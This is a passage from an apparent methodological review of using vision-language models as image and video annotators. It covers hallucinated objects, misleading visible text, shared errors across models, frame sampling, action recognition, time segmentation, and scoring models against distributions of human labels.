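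An editing experiment supports the explanation that the scene causes the error. Mohammad and Younis erased an object from a photograph, left its usual companions in place, and asked models whether the object was there. For comparison, they asked about an unrelated object that was also absent from the edited image. The difference between the two error rates measures how far the scene misleads a model. Across 18 models, this difference correlated at 0.78 with the rate of false "yes" answers on unedited COCO photographs.

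A model's general accuracy is a poor predictor of this weakness. The 18 models' ranking on questions about random objects barely correlated with their ranking on questions about objects that the scene suggested (−0.15). Someone choosing a model to check whether workers on a building site are wearing helmets should therefore test it on photographs of building sites without helmets.

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* that models often answer from the wording of a question and general knowledge instead of the picture. They took 540 images with existing questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. Gemini wrote the hardest set from the image alone, without the original question. Accuracy fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9% on this set for Gemini itself, from 64.6% to 31.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from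 49.8% to 10.0% for Phi-4 Multimodal.

The drop in accuracy from the original questions to the new ones is weak evidence that the models had been guessing from the text. When Singla and colleagues withheld the images, six open models answered only 5 to 9% of the original questions correctly, compared with 40 to 69% with the images, so the models can't have been answering most of these questions correctly from the text alone. The new questions were also harder, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers that Gemini had written for the hardest set.

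### Drawings, toys and visible text

ReImageNet's annotators marked which images had certain features, so we can check whether models do better or worse on those images. The table shows the difference in percentage points between accuracy on images with each feature and accuracy on all images that contain a single ImageNet class.

| Feature | Images | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL | Gemma 4 | SigLIP2-g | EfficientNetV2 |
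|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the object requires reading text | 284 | +9.5 | +15.6 | +12.8 | +6.4 | −6.7 |
| Drawing, toy or other imitation | 410 | −2.3 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −3.8 | −9.8 |
| Reflection in a mirror or water | 228 | −2.4 | +1.2 | −0.4 | +3.7 | +2.5 |
| Five or more objects of the same class | 1,931 | +0.1 | +2.8 | +3.2 | −0.5 | +1.3 |

The three generative models lost only 1 to 2 points on drawings and toys. With 410 images, chance alone could move a score by about 4 points in either direction, so these losses may not be real. EfficientNetV2, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet, lost nearly 10 points, which is too much to attribute to chance. Volkov and colleagues suggest that learning from language helps models to generalise to unusual depictions.

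Annotators in one study first had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a toy or a gun. Similarly, anyone labelling street photographs has to decide whether a cyclist pictured in an advertisement counts as a cyclist. If the prompt doesn't specify this, the model will probably treat most such advertisements the same way.

Visible text gives the generative models a large advantage, but it can also mislead them. Mohammad and Younis altered photographs by pasting on sentences that denied the presence of a visible object. When the models' answers matched the false sentence, their confidence still averaged 0.86, compared with 0.94 on unaltered images, so filtering out low-confidence labels would miss many of these errors.

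Physical text in a scene can also mislead models. In another test, photographs showed objects with handwritten stickers that named something else. Models that were more easily misled by digitally pasted words also tended to be more affected by the stickers, with a correlation of 0.76 across 30 models. A model's resistance to misleading text is a poor predictor of its resistance to misleading scenes, so each needs a separate test.

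### Missing labels and extra labels

Models can omit correct labels or add false ones, and which error is more common depends on the task. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found mostly omissions when models judged which cultural values an image conveyed. For instance, a teacher leaning in to listen to a pupil might be a sign of equality between them. Models proposed evidence for each value, three models checked it, and a label was kept if two of the three supported it. Three people per image reviewed the same evidence and could add their own.

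The models applied 202 of 720 possible labels to 60 images, and the people applied 286. Both applied 187 of the same labels, so the models' precision was 93% and their recall was 65%. The models found 15 of the 33 labels that the people applied for one value, a preference for certainty over ambiguity.

Some of these omissions may be due to lenient annotators. They read evidence that models had already written and explained, and they accepted about 85% of it, while the majority of the models accepted 68%. A person who looked at the image without suggestions might have applied fewer labels.

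In object tagging, models often err by adding extra tags, and Qwen3-VL added many on Objects365. But RAM++, a specialised tagging model that keeps only tags that score above a fixed threshold, missed far more tags than it added on the same images. Its precision was 66% and its recall 24%, which works out at fewer than one extra tag and almost five missing tags per image.

Much of the difference comes from how much evidence each method requires before applying a label. Requiring two of three models to agree, or setting a high threshold, reduces extra labels but increases missing ones. A researcher who counts labels should measure both errors, because a model's count can be too high by three quarters even when it misses a fifth of the objects.

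### Mistakes that different models share

Repeated runs of one model repeat its systematic errors. Combining different models reduces these errors only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

A vote among seven models would have mislabelled one ImageNet photograph. The people who relabelled it saw a T-shirt, sunglasses and a bubble. Kisel and colleagues report that GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and SigLIP 2 all answered "scuba diver", three classifiers answered "snorkel", and only one model gave a valid answer, "sunglasses".

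Combining two very different models reduces labelling errors but does not eliminate them. Volkov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g because earlier work had found little correlation between their errors. On images where the two gave the same label, 4.7% of the labels were wrong, compared with 22% of GPT-5.4's labels and 11% of SigLIP2-g's across all images. If the models erred independently and chose their wrong answers at random from 1,000 classes, they would almost never give the same wrong label. In practice, both tend to confuse the correct class with the same few similar-looking ones, and some of the 4.7% may be the annotators' mistakes rather than the models'.

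Lyu and colleagues got a much worse result when they showed 60 pairs of images to three people and three models and asked which image expressed a value more strongly, with "about the same" as a third option. The models' majority answer matched the people's majority answer on only 38% of pairs. The best single model, a version of Gemini, matched it on 50%. The models agreed with one another more often than the people did (74% of pairs against 54%), but this was not evidence that they were more reliable judges.

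The models shared the error of calling too few pairs of images equal. A majority of people judged 30 pairs equal, while a majority of models judged only 5 equal. The published figures imply that the models agreed with people on just one of those 30 pairs. When people chose one image, the models chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, looked for a common cause of shared errors. He blurred the part of each image that a question was about and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. The blur made almost no difference for 40 to 97% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Six open models tended to be unaffected on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 (0.51 for models from the same family and 0.37 for others). In some examples, three models all answered that a plainly visible object was absent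 or gave the wrong colour, each with more than 99% confidence.

An answer that stays the same when the image is blurred can still be right, since a blurred bus still looks like a bus. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of questions where blurring mattered least and on none of the fifth where it mattered most. On another benchmark, the error rates were 15% where blurring mattered least and 25% where it mattered most. Zhang's correlations therefore show that models use or ignore the same parts of the same images, which makes shared errors likely but doesn't measure them.

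Larger studies exist for text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another, at least roughly double the baseline. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A Llama model that reads images and a closely related text-only model gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong.

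Wrong reference labels may partly explain the finding that more accurate models share more errors. When a reference label is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error, and such cases make up more of the apparent errors as models improve.

Mohammad and Younis took questions on which at least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the reference label, had Claude Opus 5.5 check them, and dropped the 835 it flagged. If Claude shares a mistake with the other models, this procedure removes evidence of that mistake. People are better suited to checking these questions.

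### What newer models have fixed

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, compared nine models released between 2017 and 2025 on 100 COCO photographs and 100 film stills of complicated social situations. They checked each model's description of every image for objects it had missed, misidentified or invented. When a generative model omitted an object, they asked it a follow-up question, such as whether a person near the wall was holding anything, to find out whether it had failed to detect the object or just not mentioned it.

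The models from before the generative era made many such errors on the film stills. One from 2017 missed a flashlight, mistook a doorway for a mirror and described a frisbee that wasn't there. The five generative models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made almost none of these errors, and their descriptions were about as close to the best human description as other highly rated human descriptions were. They did just as well on 100 photographs that had never been online, so memorised images don't explain the result.

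A one-sentence description is an easy test for an annotator, however, because the model can leave out anything doubtful. In a tagging job it must consider every category, including tiny or half-hidden objects. A low rate of invented objects in descriptions is therefore compatible with the high rates that Mohammad and Younis found when they asked about specific absent objects.

The only error that remained common was that people's and models' descriptions depended on different parts of the image. Murlidaran and Eckstein covered a third of the image at a time and found that covering the same part sometimes changed one description but not the other. But each comparison is noisy because it uses only three covered versions of an image, and this type of error affected the quality of the descriptions least.

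They also warn that earlier work found models weak at orientation, counting and spatial relations, which their own test didn't cover. The results on eye charts and on Humanity's First Exam suggest that newer models still have some of these problems.

### Why patterned errors matter for comparisons

In still images, the remaining errors cluster on rare categories, hidden objects, unlisted objects and scenes that suggest something that isn't there. Premise 4, that the remaining errors are scattered, is therefore false for still images. Different models share enough of these errors that combining models only partly corrects them.

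Such errors are most harmful when the groups a researcher compares contain different amounts of difficult material. Suppose bicycles appear in 20% of the street photographs from each of two cities, and a model detects 90% of the bicycles in plain view and 50% of those half hidden. In the first city, a tenth of the bicycles are half hidden. In the second, where people park them between cars, half are. The model will tag bicycles in 17.2% of the first city's photographs and 14.0% of the second's, even if it never adds a false tag. Labelling more photographs won't remove this false difference and will make it look more certain.

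An overall accuracy figure would not reveal this problem. The researcher would have to check a sample from each city by hand and compare the miss rates. The checkers need to know both cities, since they can make systematic errors too. ReImageNet's annotators all had European backgrounds, for example, and had to learn from online material what counts as an abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world.

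## Labelling actions and events in video

Video shows movement, the order and duration of events, and when they begin and end. A photograph of a cyclist with one foot on the ground could show someone getting on or off the bicycle, and only the order of frames in a video shows which.

A model could label fixed-camera footage of the street from the earlier examples in three ways. The simplest is to label a whole clip, for example by saying whether a cyclist signals a turn at any point in a given minute. Event detection means finding every signal in an hour of footage, so each missed or falsely detected signal counts as an error. Time-segment labelling also gives the start and end of each signal. A model that labels whole clips well can still be poor at the other two tasks.

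### Actions that fall between frames

Suppose the cyclist holds out an arm for half a second, from 12.3 to 12.8 seconds into the clip, and the model receives one frame per second. The frames at 12 and 13 seconds both show two hands on the handlebars, so no model could find the signal in them.

If an action lasts d seconds and starts at a random moment, and the frames are s seconds apart, the chance that at least one frame catches it is d/s, up to a maximum of 1. Showing movement takes at least two frames, and the chance of catching two is d/s − 1, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. For the half-second signal:

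| Frames sent to the model | Gap between frames | Chance of at least one frame | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 from a one-minute clip | 3.75 s | 13% | 0% |
| 1 per second | 1 s | 50% | 0% |
| 2 per second | 0.5 s | 100% | 0% |
| 4 per second | 0.25 s | 100% | 100% |

Running the model again doesn't help, because it receives the same frames each time. Shifting the frames by half a second would.

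Fong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward video-LLM driven workflow for behavioral segmentation and scoring in mice*, measured the effect of sampling by slowing footage down. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether mice reaching for a drop of water got it and drank it. Each clip covered six seconds at 54 frames per second, or 324 frames. Gemini samples one frame per second of playing time, so it would have received only about six. The researchers re-encoded the clips to play at one frame per second, so that each lasted over five minutes and Gemini received every frame.

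Playing the clips at two frames per second halved the number of frames Gemini received but didn't change average accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at six frames per second or faster, so even nine frames for each second of real time were too few for this task. A user who uploaded the original clips would unknowingly have given Gemini far fewer.

Long recordings have the same problem on a larger scale. *RoboGaze* (2026) tests whether models can find brief faults in computer-generated videos of robots, such as a hand passing through a cup. On the long clips, a sample of sixteen evenly spaced frames skipped 68% of the faults people had marked. The remedy is to process the video in short windows, which takes a lot of computation. *VISTA* (2026), a system for labelling behaviour in lectures, splits an hour-long lecture into 719 windows and takes about 32 hours of GPU time to process them.

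### Naming specialised actions

Giving a model more frames doesn't help if it can't tell two actions apart. *VideoNet* (Yadav, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 actions from 37 fields, including figure skating, crochet and neurological examinations. Many of the actions differ only in detail. In skating, for example, a flip jump differs from a Salchow in the use of the toe pick.

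The benchmark has five clips per action, most of them around five seconds long. Crowd workers used written definitions to find the clips online, and three other workers voted on whether each clip showed the action. Experts, or trained checkers where no expert was available, then reviewed 620 of the labels and found 97.6% correct, so wrong labels explain little of the models' errors.

Each multiple-choice question offers the correct action and three similar ones from the same field. The yes/no questions ask whether a clip shows a named action. Half of the clips show that action, and the other half show a similar one.

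| | Multiple choice (chance about 25%) | Yes/no (chance 50%) | Yes/no with three example clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.9% | 72.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0% | 72.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 72.9% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.0% | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| Non-expert people | 68.5% | 69.1% | 82.7% |

GPT-5 had the best yes/no score, 72.9%. Because half of the right answers are "yes", agreement expected by chance is 50%, so the score corresponds to a kappa of only 0.46.

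Without examples, the best models do slightly better than non-experts who have read a definition of the action. Each human score is a majority vote of three people, so a single non-expert would probably do worse. The ranking changes after three example clips of the action, which raised people's scores by 13.6 points and Qwen's by 7.0 (before rounding) but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 4.8. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained almost 5, so the loss isn't typical of the whole Gemini family. Because the effect varies by model, it is worth checking that example clips help a particular model before including them in its prompt.

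Further tests suggest that frame sampling isn't the main problem. Yadav and colleagues gave models only the middle frame of each clip, then the full video. Open models improved only slightly with the full video, which suggests that they relied mostly on the setting and the objects in view, while the GPT models improved more. Sampling more than one frame per second added little for GPT-5.4, even for sports. Adding a definition of the action barely helped the commercial models, so their errors seem to come from failing to recognise the action in the footage rather than from lacking information about what it is.

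Models can sometimes identify an action from the setting alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.1% on multiple-choice questions about food, where an air fryer in the picture is enough to identify "air-frying", but 58.6% on dance. People also find it hard to tell similar actions apart. After seeing examples, they accepted 94.4% of the clips that showed the action, but rejected only 71.9% of those that showed a similar one.

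Other automatic methods also risk judging an action by appearance. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, a VBench metric gave a full action score to a generated video of a baby that stayed asleep when it should have woken, and zero to one of an animated baby that woke and stretched.

### Long lists of similar actions

Giving a model the list of permitted actions can lower its accuracy. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Pang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on COIN, a collection of instructional videos with 750 kinds of step. The model was right 16.1% of the time when they asked an open question and 11.9% when they listed all 750 step names in the prompt. In both cases, a program matched the reply to the nearest step name. A model they trained on the task reached 67.3%.

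They suspect that the long list made the instructions harder to follow. The action names are also a problem because many share words, such as "add onion" and "add rice". When the team trained models to select an action directly instead of writing its name word by word, accuracy rose and the mistakes were spread over fewer wrong actions. This supports their explanation for trained models, but the off-the-shelf result comes from only one small model from 2025. On ImageNet, a full list helped some models and hurt others.

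Off-the-shelf models can also favour certain labels whatever the video shows. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-MELO*, studied micro-gestures, which are small movements such as pressing the lips together. On one collection, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 16% accuracy across the categories, and its answers piled up on a few labels. The researchers corrected for this as follows:

1. They computed how improbable the model made the wording of each label, given the clip. A lower score means a better match.
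2. They repeated this with the picture blanked out, which exposes the labels that the model favours without any visual evidence.
3. They repeated it again with one frame shown throughout, which keeps people's appearance but removes the movement.
4. They subtracted the second and third sets of scores from the first, and combined the results.

Subtracting the blank-video scores alone raised accuracy from 3.6% to 20.4%. The starting accuracy was so low because scoring labels this way concentrated the model's answers on certain labels even more than asking it for an answer did. Zooming in on the hands and face without the correction left accuracy at 3.6%. With the correction, close-ups helped, and the full system reached 26.8%. The model therefore had two separate problems, a strong preference for certain labels and too little detail of the movement.

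The correction is useful for diagnosis but impractical for annotation. It took 585 model calls and almost seven minutes per clip. Another small model, MiMo-VL-7B, scored 24.5% when prompted in the ordinary way.

### Movement without scenery

Psychologists study the perception of movement with point-light displays, in which a dozen or so moving dots mark a person's joints and everything else is black. In *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) showed models 158 such displays of single people walking, dancing, mopping and so on. Two people chose the right action from three options about 93% of the time. Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged between 34% and 41% across multiple-choice questions and free descriptions. Their scores on the multiple-choice questions alone, where guessing would give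 33%, were similarly poor.

The models received only eight consecutive frames, each 128 pixels square. If the displays ran at 30 frames per second, those frames covered about a quarter of a second, which is too short for a single step. It is therefore unclear how much of the models' apparently complete failure to recognise movement was due to this sampling and how much to poor recognition.

Gestures separate the two causes better, because many of them are poses that one frame can show. Käs, Burenko and colleagues (2025), in *How do Foundation Models Compare to Skeleton-Based Approaches for Gesture Recognition*, filmed people making 14 signals for warehouse robots, with a further class, "Other", for everything else. They tested three methods on 1,766 four-second clips:

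| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the positions of the joints | 94.4% |
| V-JEPA, a general video model, with a trained classifier on top | 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, off-the-shelf | 42.1% |

About 44% of the clips belong to "Other", so a program that always answered "Other" would have been more accurate than Gemini. Gemini missed 90% of the "left" signals and 51% of the "right" ones, often confusing the two. Both signals are an arm held out to one side, and the prompt specified which arm, so neither sampling nor a vague definition explains the mistake. Sending sixteen separate frames instead of the video file lowered accuracy to 34.7%.

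Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old, and newer models would probably do better. The two specialised methods were also trained on thousands of labelled gestures. For a fixed set of signals that people will use for years, collecting labelled examples may be more worthwhile than refining a prompt.

### Scoring animal behaviour

Fong and colleagues' mouse study tested recognition in a task where sampling wasn't the limit. They compared the models with the more experienced of two trained human scorers, on equal numbers of successful and failed reaches, so guessing would score 50%. The results section gives 71% for Qwen3-VL-30B and 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the abstract gives 67% and 74%, respectively. The two models are close in both sets of figures. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50% and VideoLLaMA3 40%, and both labelled almost every reach a failure.

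The two human scorers agreed at an average kappa of 0.69 to 0.83, depending on whether the researchers had recently induced a stroke in the mice. Gemini's average kappa with the experienced scorer was 0.43 and varied widely between sessions.

To find out what the labels depended on, Fong and colleagues blurred parts of the picture in the nine sessions where Qwen3-VL-30B had been most accurate. Blurring either paw made no significant difference to accuracy (94% to 95%), but blurring the snout and mouth reduced it to 67%. This is reassuring, because a reach counted as successful only if the mouse drank the water. But when the researchers showed only the mouth area, Qwen labelled every trial a failure, so the labels also depended on the surroundings. Because the test covers only these nine sessions, it can't explain the errors in the others.

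Gemini also wrote a timeline of about five entries for each clip. An expert judged the whole timeline correct in 549 of 1,058 clips, a generous measure because the expert could see Gemini's answers while judging. In 92% of clips, Gemini was right about whether the mouse's tongue touched the water, but it was much worse at estimating how much the mouse drank. When the researchers removed water from a drop with a pipette, Gemini had trouble with changes of about a quarter of the volume.

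Off-the-shelf models are also less accurate than trained ones at labelling common classroom behaviour. *VISTA* compared MiniCPM-V-4.5, an open model, before and after training on the task. The untrained version was about 9 points less accurate on frequent behaviours and equally accurate on moderately common ones, and its recall on rare ones was 5 to 10 points lower.

### What sound adds

Sampled frames leave out the soundtrack, where a gunshot or a scream may be the clearest evidence of violence. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) asked whether a security operator would need to look at each of 799 clips, mostly from films and online videos. A model that takes both picture and sound reached an F1 of 0.968 against the existing labels, compared with 0.77 for flagging every clip.

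Two people also labelled some of the clips and recorded the evidence they used. They agreed on 29 of the 30 clips that both labelled. One relied on sound in 82% of the clips they flagged, and the other in 94%.

The measured benefit of sound was nevertheless small. In a second system, separate models converted the picture, speech and other sounds into text, and a language model classified each clip from that text. Adding the non-speech sounds raised its F1 by 0.012, probably because the violence was usually visible as well. The first annotator had used visual evidence in every clip they flagged.

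The sound detector was also inconsistent. Where an annotator had relied on sound, it detected a relevant noise in 76% of shooting segments but only 11% of abuse segments. Sound could matter more with a better detector or with footage in which more happens off camera.

The wording of a prompt also caused errors. The researchers asked a model to describe the picture, using a prompt that listed weapons, fire, vehicles and injuries and told it to leave out any that it didn't see. The model instead ended 91% of its descriptions by stating that none were visible, sometimes just after describing a gun. A program that searched these descriptions for the word "weapons" would have flagged nearly all of them. With a neutral prompt, only 6% of descriptions contained any denial.

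### Finding events and marking their limits

The usual measure for time segments is intersection over union (IoU), the time two segments share divided by the total time they cover together. If a cyclist crosses the road from 0:12 to 0:15 and a model marks 0:13 to 0:17, the segments share two seconds out of five, so the IoU is 0.4.

Sampling limits this score even when recognition is perfect. Suppose the crossing runs from 12.4 to 15.4 seconds. At one frame per second, the cyclist is on the road in the frames at 13, 14 and 15 seconds. A model that marks the crossing as 13 to 15 seconds labels every frame correctly, but its IoU is 0.67.

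People don't mark identical segments either. In the violence study, the two annotators' segments had a median IoU of 0.78 and a mean of 0.73 over 20 clips, though on one clip it was 0.18. The model did worse, despite being nearly perfect on whole clips. Of the seconds it marked as violent, 64.5% were violent according to the dataset's labels, and it found 56% of all the violent seconds. Pooling the seconds from all clips gives an IoU of about 0.43.

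Part of the problem was that the model tracked time poorly and often gave times after the end of the clip. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore cut the video into 20-second pieces and labelled each with its start and end time. The share of violent seconds that the model found rose to 80%, but the share of seconds it marked that were violent fell to 55%. The pooled IoU rose only to about 0.49.

Asking a model to search for events also leads to false alarms. In *RoboGaze*, 210 of the 914 robot videos contained no fault. With an ordinary prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported at least one fault in 81% of these clean videos and GPT-5.5 in 84%.

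The RoboGaze system reduces this by dividing the work. It lists the steps the robot should carry out, examines the video in four-second windows, sends each window to prompts specialised in particular kinds of fault, and uses a final prompt to check every suspected fault against the footage. With Gemini, false alarms fell to 9% of clean videos, compared with 7% for people. For the faults it matched to human ones, the average IoU rose from 0.41 to 0.63, compared with 0.69 between people.

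The final check prevented most false alarms. Without it, another model, Gemma 4, raised false alarms on 79% of clean videos instead of 14%. But the check also discarded some correct detections, lowering the share of severe faults found from 94% to 91%.

Examples can help with detection too. Fong and colleagues asked Gemini to find lever presses and drinking in 20 videos of rats. With a few labelled images added to the prompt, it found 32 of the 40 presses, up from 27, and 22 of the 26 drinks, up from 13. Its estimates of when the detected events happened didn't improve significantly.

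Locating an action may be easier than naming it. Yadav and colleagues judged that Gemini 2.5 Flash found where actions start and end well enough to build a training set from its segments, but they took the action names from the videos' titles and transcripts. A small model trained on the best version of this set gained 11.5 points on their multiple-choice test, which implies that many of the segments were usable.

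### Actions without a clear definition

Some disagreements remain even if the model receives every frame and recognises everything in them. A wave, for example, could begin when the arm starts to rise or when the hand first moves from side to side. Käs and colleagues warn that their human labels may be inconsistent from frame to frame for this reason, and they scored whole four-second clips instead. They also suspect that their description of the "Other" label as random movements was too vague for Gemini.

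The violence study has several such cases. Both annotators answered "unsure" for a clip of a dead whale bursting as people cut it open, which the dataset labels an explosion. The researchers also examined 40 clips that a weaker system got wrong and a better one got right, and found the dataset's label debatable in nine. One of the nine shows a man pointing a gun at a guard but is labelled "normal".

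Small changes to a definition can greatly change how many events a model marks. When Mokhtari and colleagues' definition of a spoken threat included giving orders, their model marked 715 lines of dialogue as threats. When they restricted the definition to threats of violence, the number fell to 129.

People can agree closely even on subtle behaviour when the questions are clear. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), experts watched silent videos of young children and answered questions about how people were interacting. Their agreement was between 0.73 and 0.79 on a form of kappa for more than two annotators. But people still make mistakes on clear questions. On *ActionLens* (2026), which tests whether models connect actions with the right place and time, people who watched every clip in full matched the reference answer on 91% of questions.

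### Patterned errors in video

Premise 4, that the remaining errors are scattered, is false for video too. Sampling frames adds a pattern of errors that still images don't have, because the model is more likely to miss shorter actions. Suppose cyclists signal in 20% of the clips from each of two cities, but hold out an arm for one second in the first city and half a second in the second. At one frame per second, a model that recognises every signal in the sampled frames will report signals in 20% of clips from the first city and 10% from the second.

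Models also make systematic recognition errors, such as confusing left with right or overusing a few labels. Sending more frames won't correct these errors.

A user can check a small sample to find out why the model's labels differ from people's. If a label changes when the clip is slowed down so that the model receives more frames, the label depends on frame sampling. If the label stays wrong in the slowed clip and people agree on the right one, the model has probably failed to recognise the action. If people who have watched the whole clip disagree about the label, its definition needs to be clarified before anyone scores the model against it.

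## Labels on which people themselves disagree

Two careful people can label the same face "sad" and "neutral" without either being wrong, because the expression may contain a little of both. But if the reference label is "neutral", then "sad" counts as an error, whether a person or a model chose it. Premise 3, that the human labels used for comparison are right, assumes that each item has one right label, which isn't true for some tasks.

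### Disagreement and error

A single reference label makes sense when there is a fact for it to match. An annotator who overlooks a bicycle has made a mistake, and a second look will show it. A single label also makes sense when a rule can settle the question, such as whether a cyclist in an advertisement counts as a cyclist.

Some disagreement comes from missing rules. In *GPT-4o for Visual Political Communication*, Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff (2025) sorted Instagram images from Germany's 2021 election campaign into types such as "campaign event" and "behind the scenes". In test runs, annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.29 to 0.37. The researchers then wrote a decision tree of nine yes/no questions, such as whether a politician is interacting with people off stage, and alpha averaged 0.76 across the questions. The results aren't quite comparable, because an image's final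 type depends on several of the questions, but the gain is large enough to suggest that much of the original disagreement was about what the categories meant.

Some disagreements remain even when the question is clear. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, asked five people whether a photograph made a statement true, made it false or left it open. The same people had already judged the statement against a written caption of the photograph. Disagreement was lower with the photograph than with the caption for 63 of the 225 statements and higher for 85.

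The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. It averaged 5.4 on the 92 photographs where all five agreed, and 4.8 on those where they split three to two. People who had merely been guessing would probably have reported less. (Riedler and colleagues picked statements for which the switch to a photograph was likely to matter, so disagreement is probably less common in ordinary collections.)

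When people stand by different answers, or when the research is about perception itself, it is better to keep the distribution of their labels, such as 60% "sad" and 40% "neutral". If 60% of residents find each of 100 streets inviting, a majority vote labels all 100 streets "inviting" and discards the other 40% of opinions.

### Scoring a model against a distribution

Suppose ten people label a face, and six say "sad" and four say "neutral". A simple score for a model is the total variation distance between its probabilities, q, and the shares of people, p:

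TVD = ½ × Σ |p_k − q_k|

where k runs over the labels. It is the share of probability that would have to move to another label for the two distributions to match. A common alternative is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q) / 2:

JSD = √(½ × Σ p_k log₂(p_k / m_k) + ½ × Σ q_k log₂(q_k / m_k))

Both run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common.

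| Model's probabilities | Matches the majority? | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% sad, 45% neutral | Yes | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 45% sad, 55% neutral | No | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 100% sad | Yes | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 100% happy | No | 1 | 1 |

The second and fourth models have the same accuracy against the majority label, although the second is closer to the ten people's answers than the fourth, which is certain the face is sad.

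A small panel limits how well a model can score. If 60% of all people would say "sad" and the rest "neutral", a model that predicted these shares would still have an average total variation distance of 0.17 from random panels of five, and 0.12 from panels of ten, because most panels don't split exactly 60 to 40.

Riedler and colleagues tested 13 open models in this way, using the probabilities each model gave to the three possible answers. The models' average total variation distances ranged from 0.19 to 0.34 for captions and from 0.39 to 0.56 for photographs. Judging by the published splits, a program that ignored the picture and gave every answer a probability of one third would score about 0.50 on the photographs. The best model did only modestly better than that, and the worst model did worse.

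The models' uncertainty also correlated only weakly with people's uncertainty about the photographs, with a median correlation of 0.15. Someone who selects the images on which a model is uncertain will therefore miss most of the images on which people disagree. The largest of these models had 27 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may do better.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained classifiers on either the full distribution of human labels or the majority vote, using three datasets of text and images. Those trained on distributions were at least as accurate, and their uncertainty followed people's more closely. Singh and colleagues argue that the distribution is the correct target when annotators legitimately disagree. The method also seems to be useful when people disagree about something that has a right answer, because one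 of the datasets was CIFAR-10H, in which people disagree about what tiny, blurred photographs show.

### Social judgements about film scenes

*GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* (Santavirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed comparison with human ratings. Despite the title, the published results come from GPT-4.1. The model rated 468 film stills and 234 short film clips on 136 social features, from "sitting" and "crying" to "morally righteous". Ten people had rated each feature of each still and clip on a sliding scale. For clips, the model received eight frames and a transcript of the speech. Santavirta and colleagues averaged the model's ratings over five runs.

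The model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.79 for both images and video. That figure pools all the features, so it partly reflects the model's ratings matching general differences between features, such as talking being more common in films than crying. The table gives averages of correlations calculated separately for each feature.

| | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the average of ten people | 0.74 | 0.74 |
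| One person with the average of the others | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average of five people with the average of the other five | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Features on which the model beat one person | 95% | 85% |
| Features on which the model beat five people | 43% | 17% |

An average of several people is a harder standard because individual quirks partly cancel out. One rater may find every character hostile and another may miss sarcasm, but the average stays close to what the group has in common. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r, and their quirks are independent, the averages of two groups of k people correlate at

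kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.375, two individuals agree rather poorly, but two groups of five reach 0.75, the figure for images.

The comparison with five people slightly favors the model, because the model was compared with an average of ten people, while each group of five was compared with another group of five, whose average is noisier. By the same formula, a group of five would correlate with a separate group of ten at about 0.80 for images and 0.85 for video, compared with the model's 0.74. The model is therefore roughly as good as an average of three people for images and two for video. Premise 1, that models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, holds here for a single rater but not for a panel of five.

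The model did worst on video features that depend on sound or on how events unfold. Its correlation with people was 0.93 for "crying" but 0.27 for "ignoring someone". It was clearly worse than a single person on yelling and whispering, which a transcript doesn't record. It also rated faintly present features lower than people did.

The model refused to rate 17 images and six clips on all five attempts, mostly because they showed sex. A researcher studying intimacy on screen would therefore lack ratings for the most relevant scenes.

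Santavirta and colleagues then used the ratings to look for brain areas that respond to each feature in 97 people watching film clips. Maps of how many features each area responded to were almost the same with the model's ratings as with people's, with a correlation of 0.95. The match was less reliable for single features. On average, about a quarter of the locations found with the model's ratings were not found with human ratings, and for "feeling lonely" the share was nearly all. The model's ratings cost $100, and the human ratings cost more than $10,000.

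### Impressions of a street

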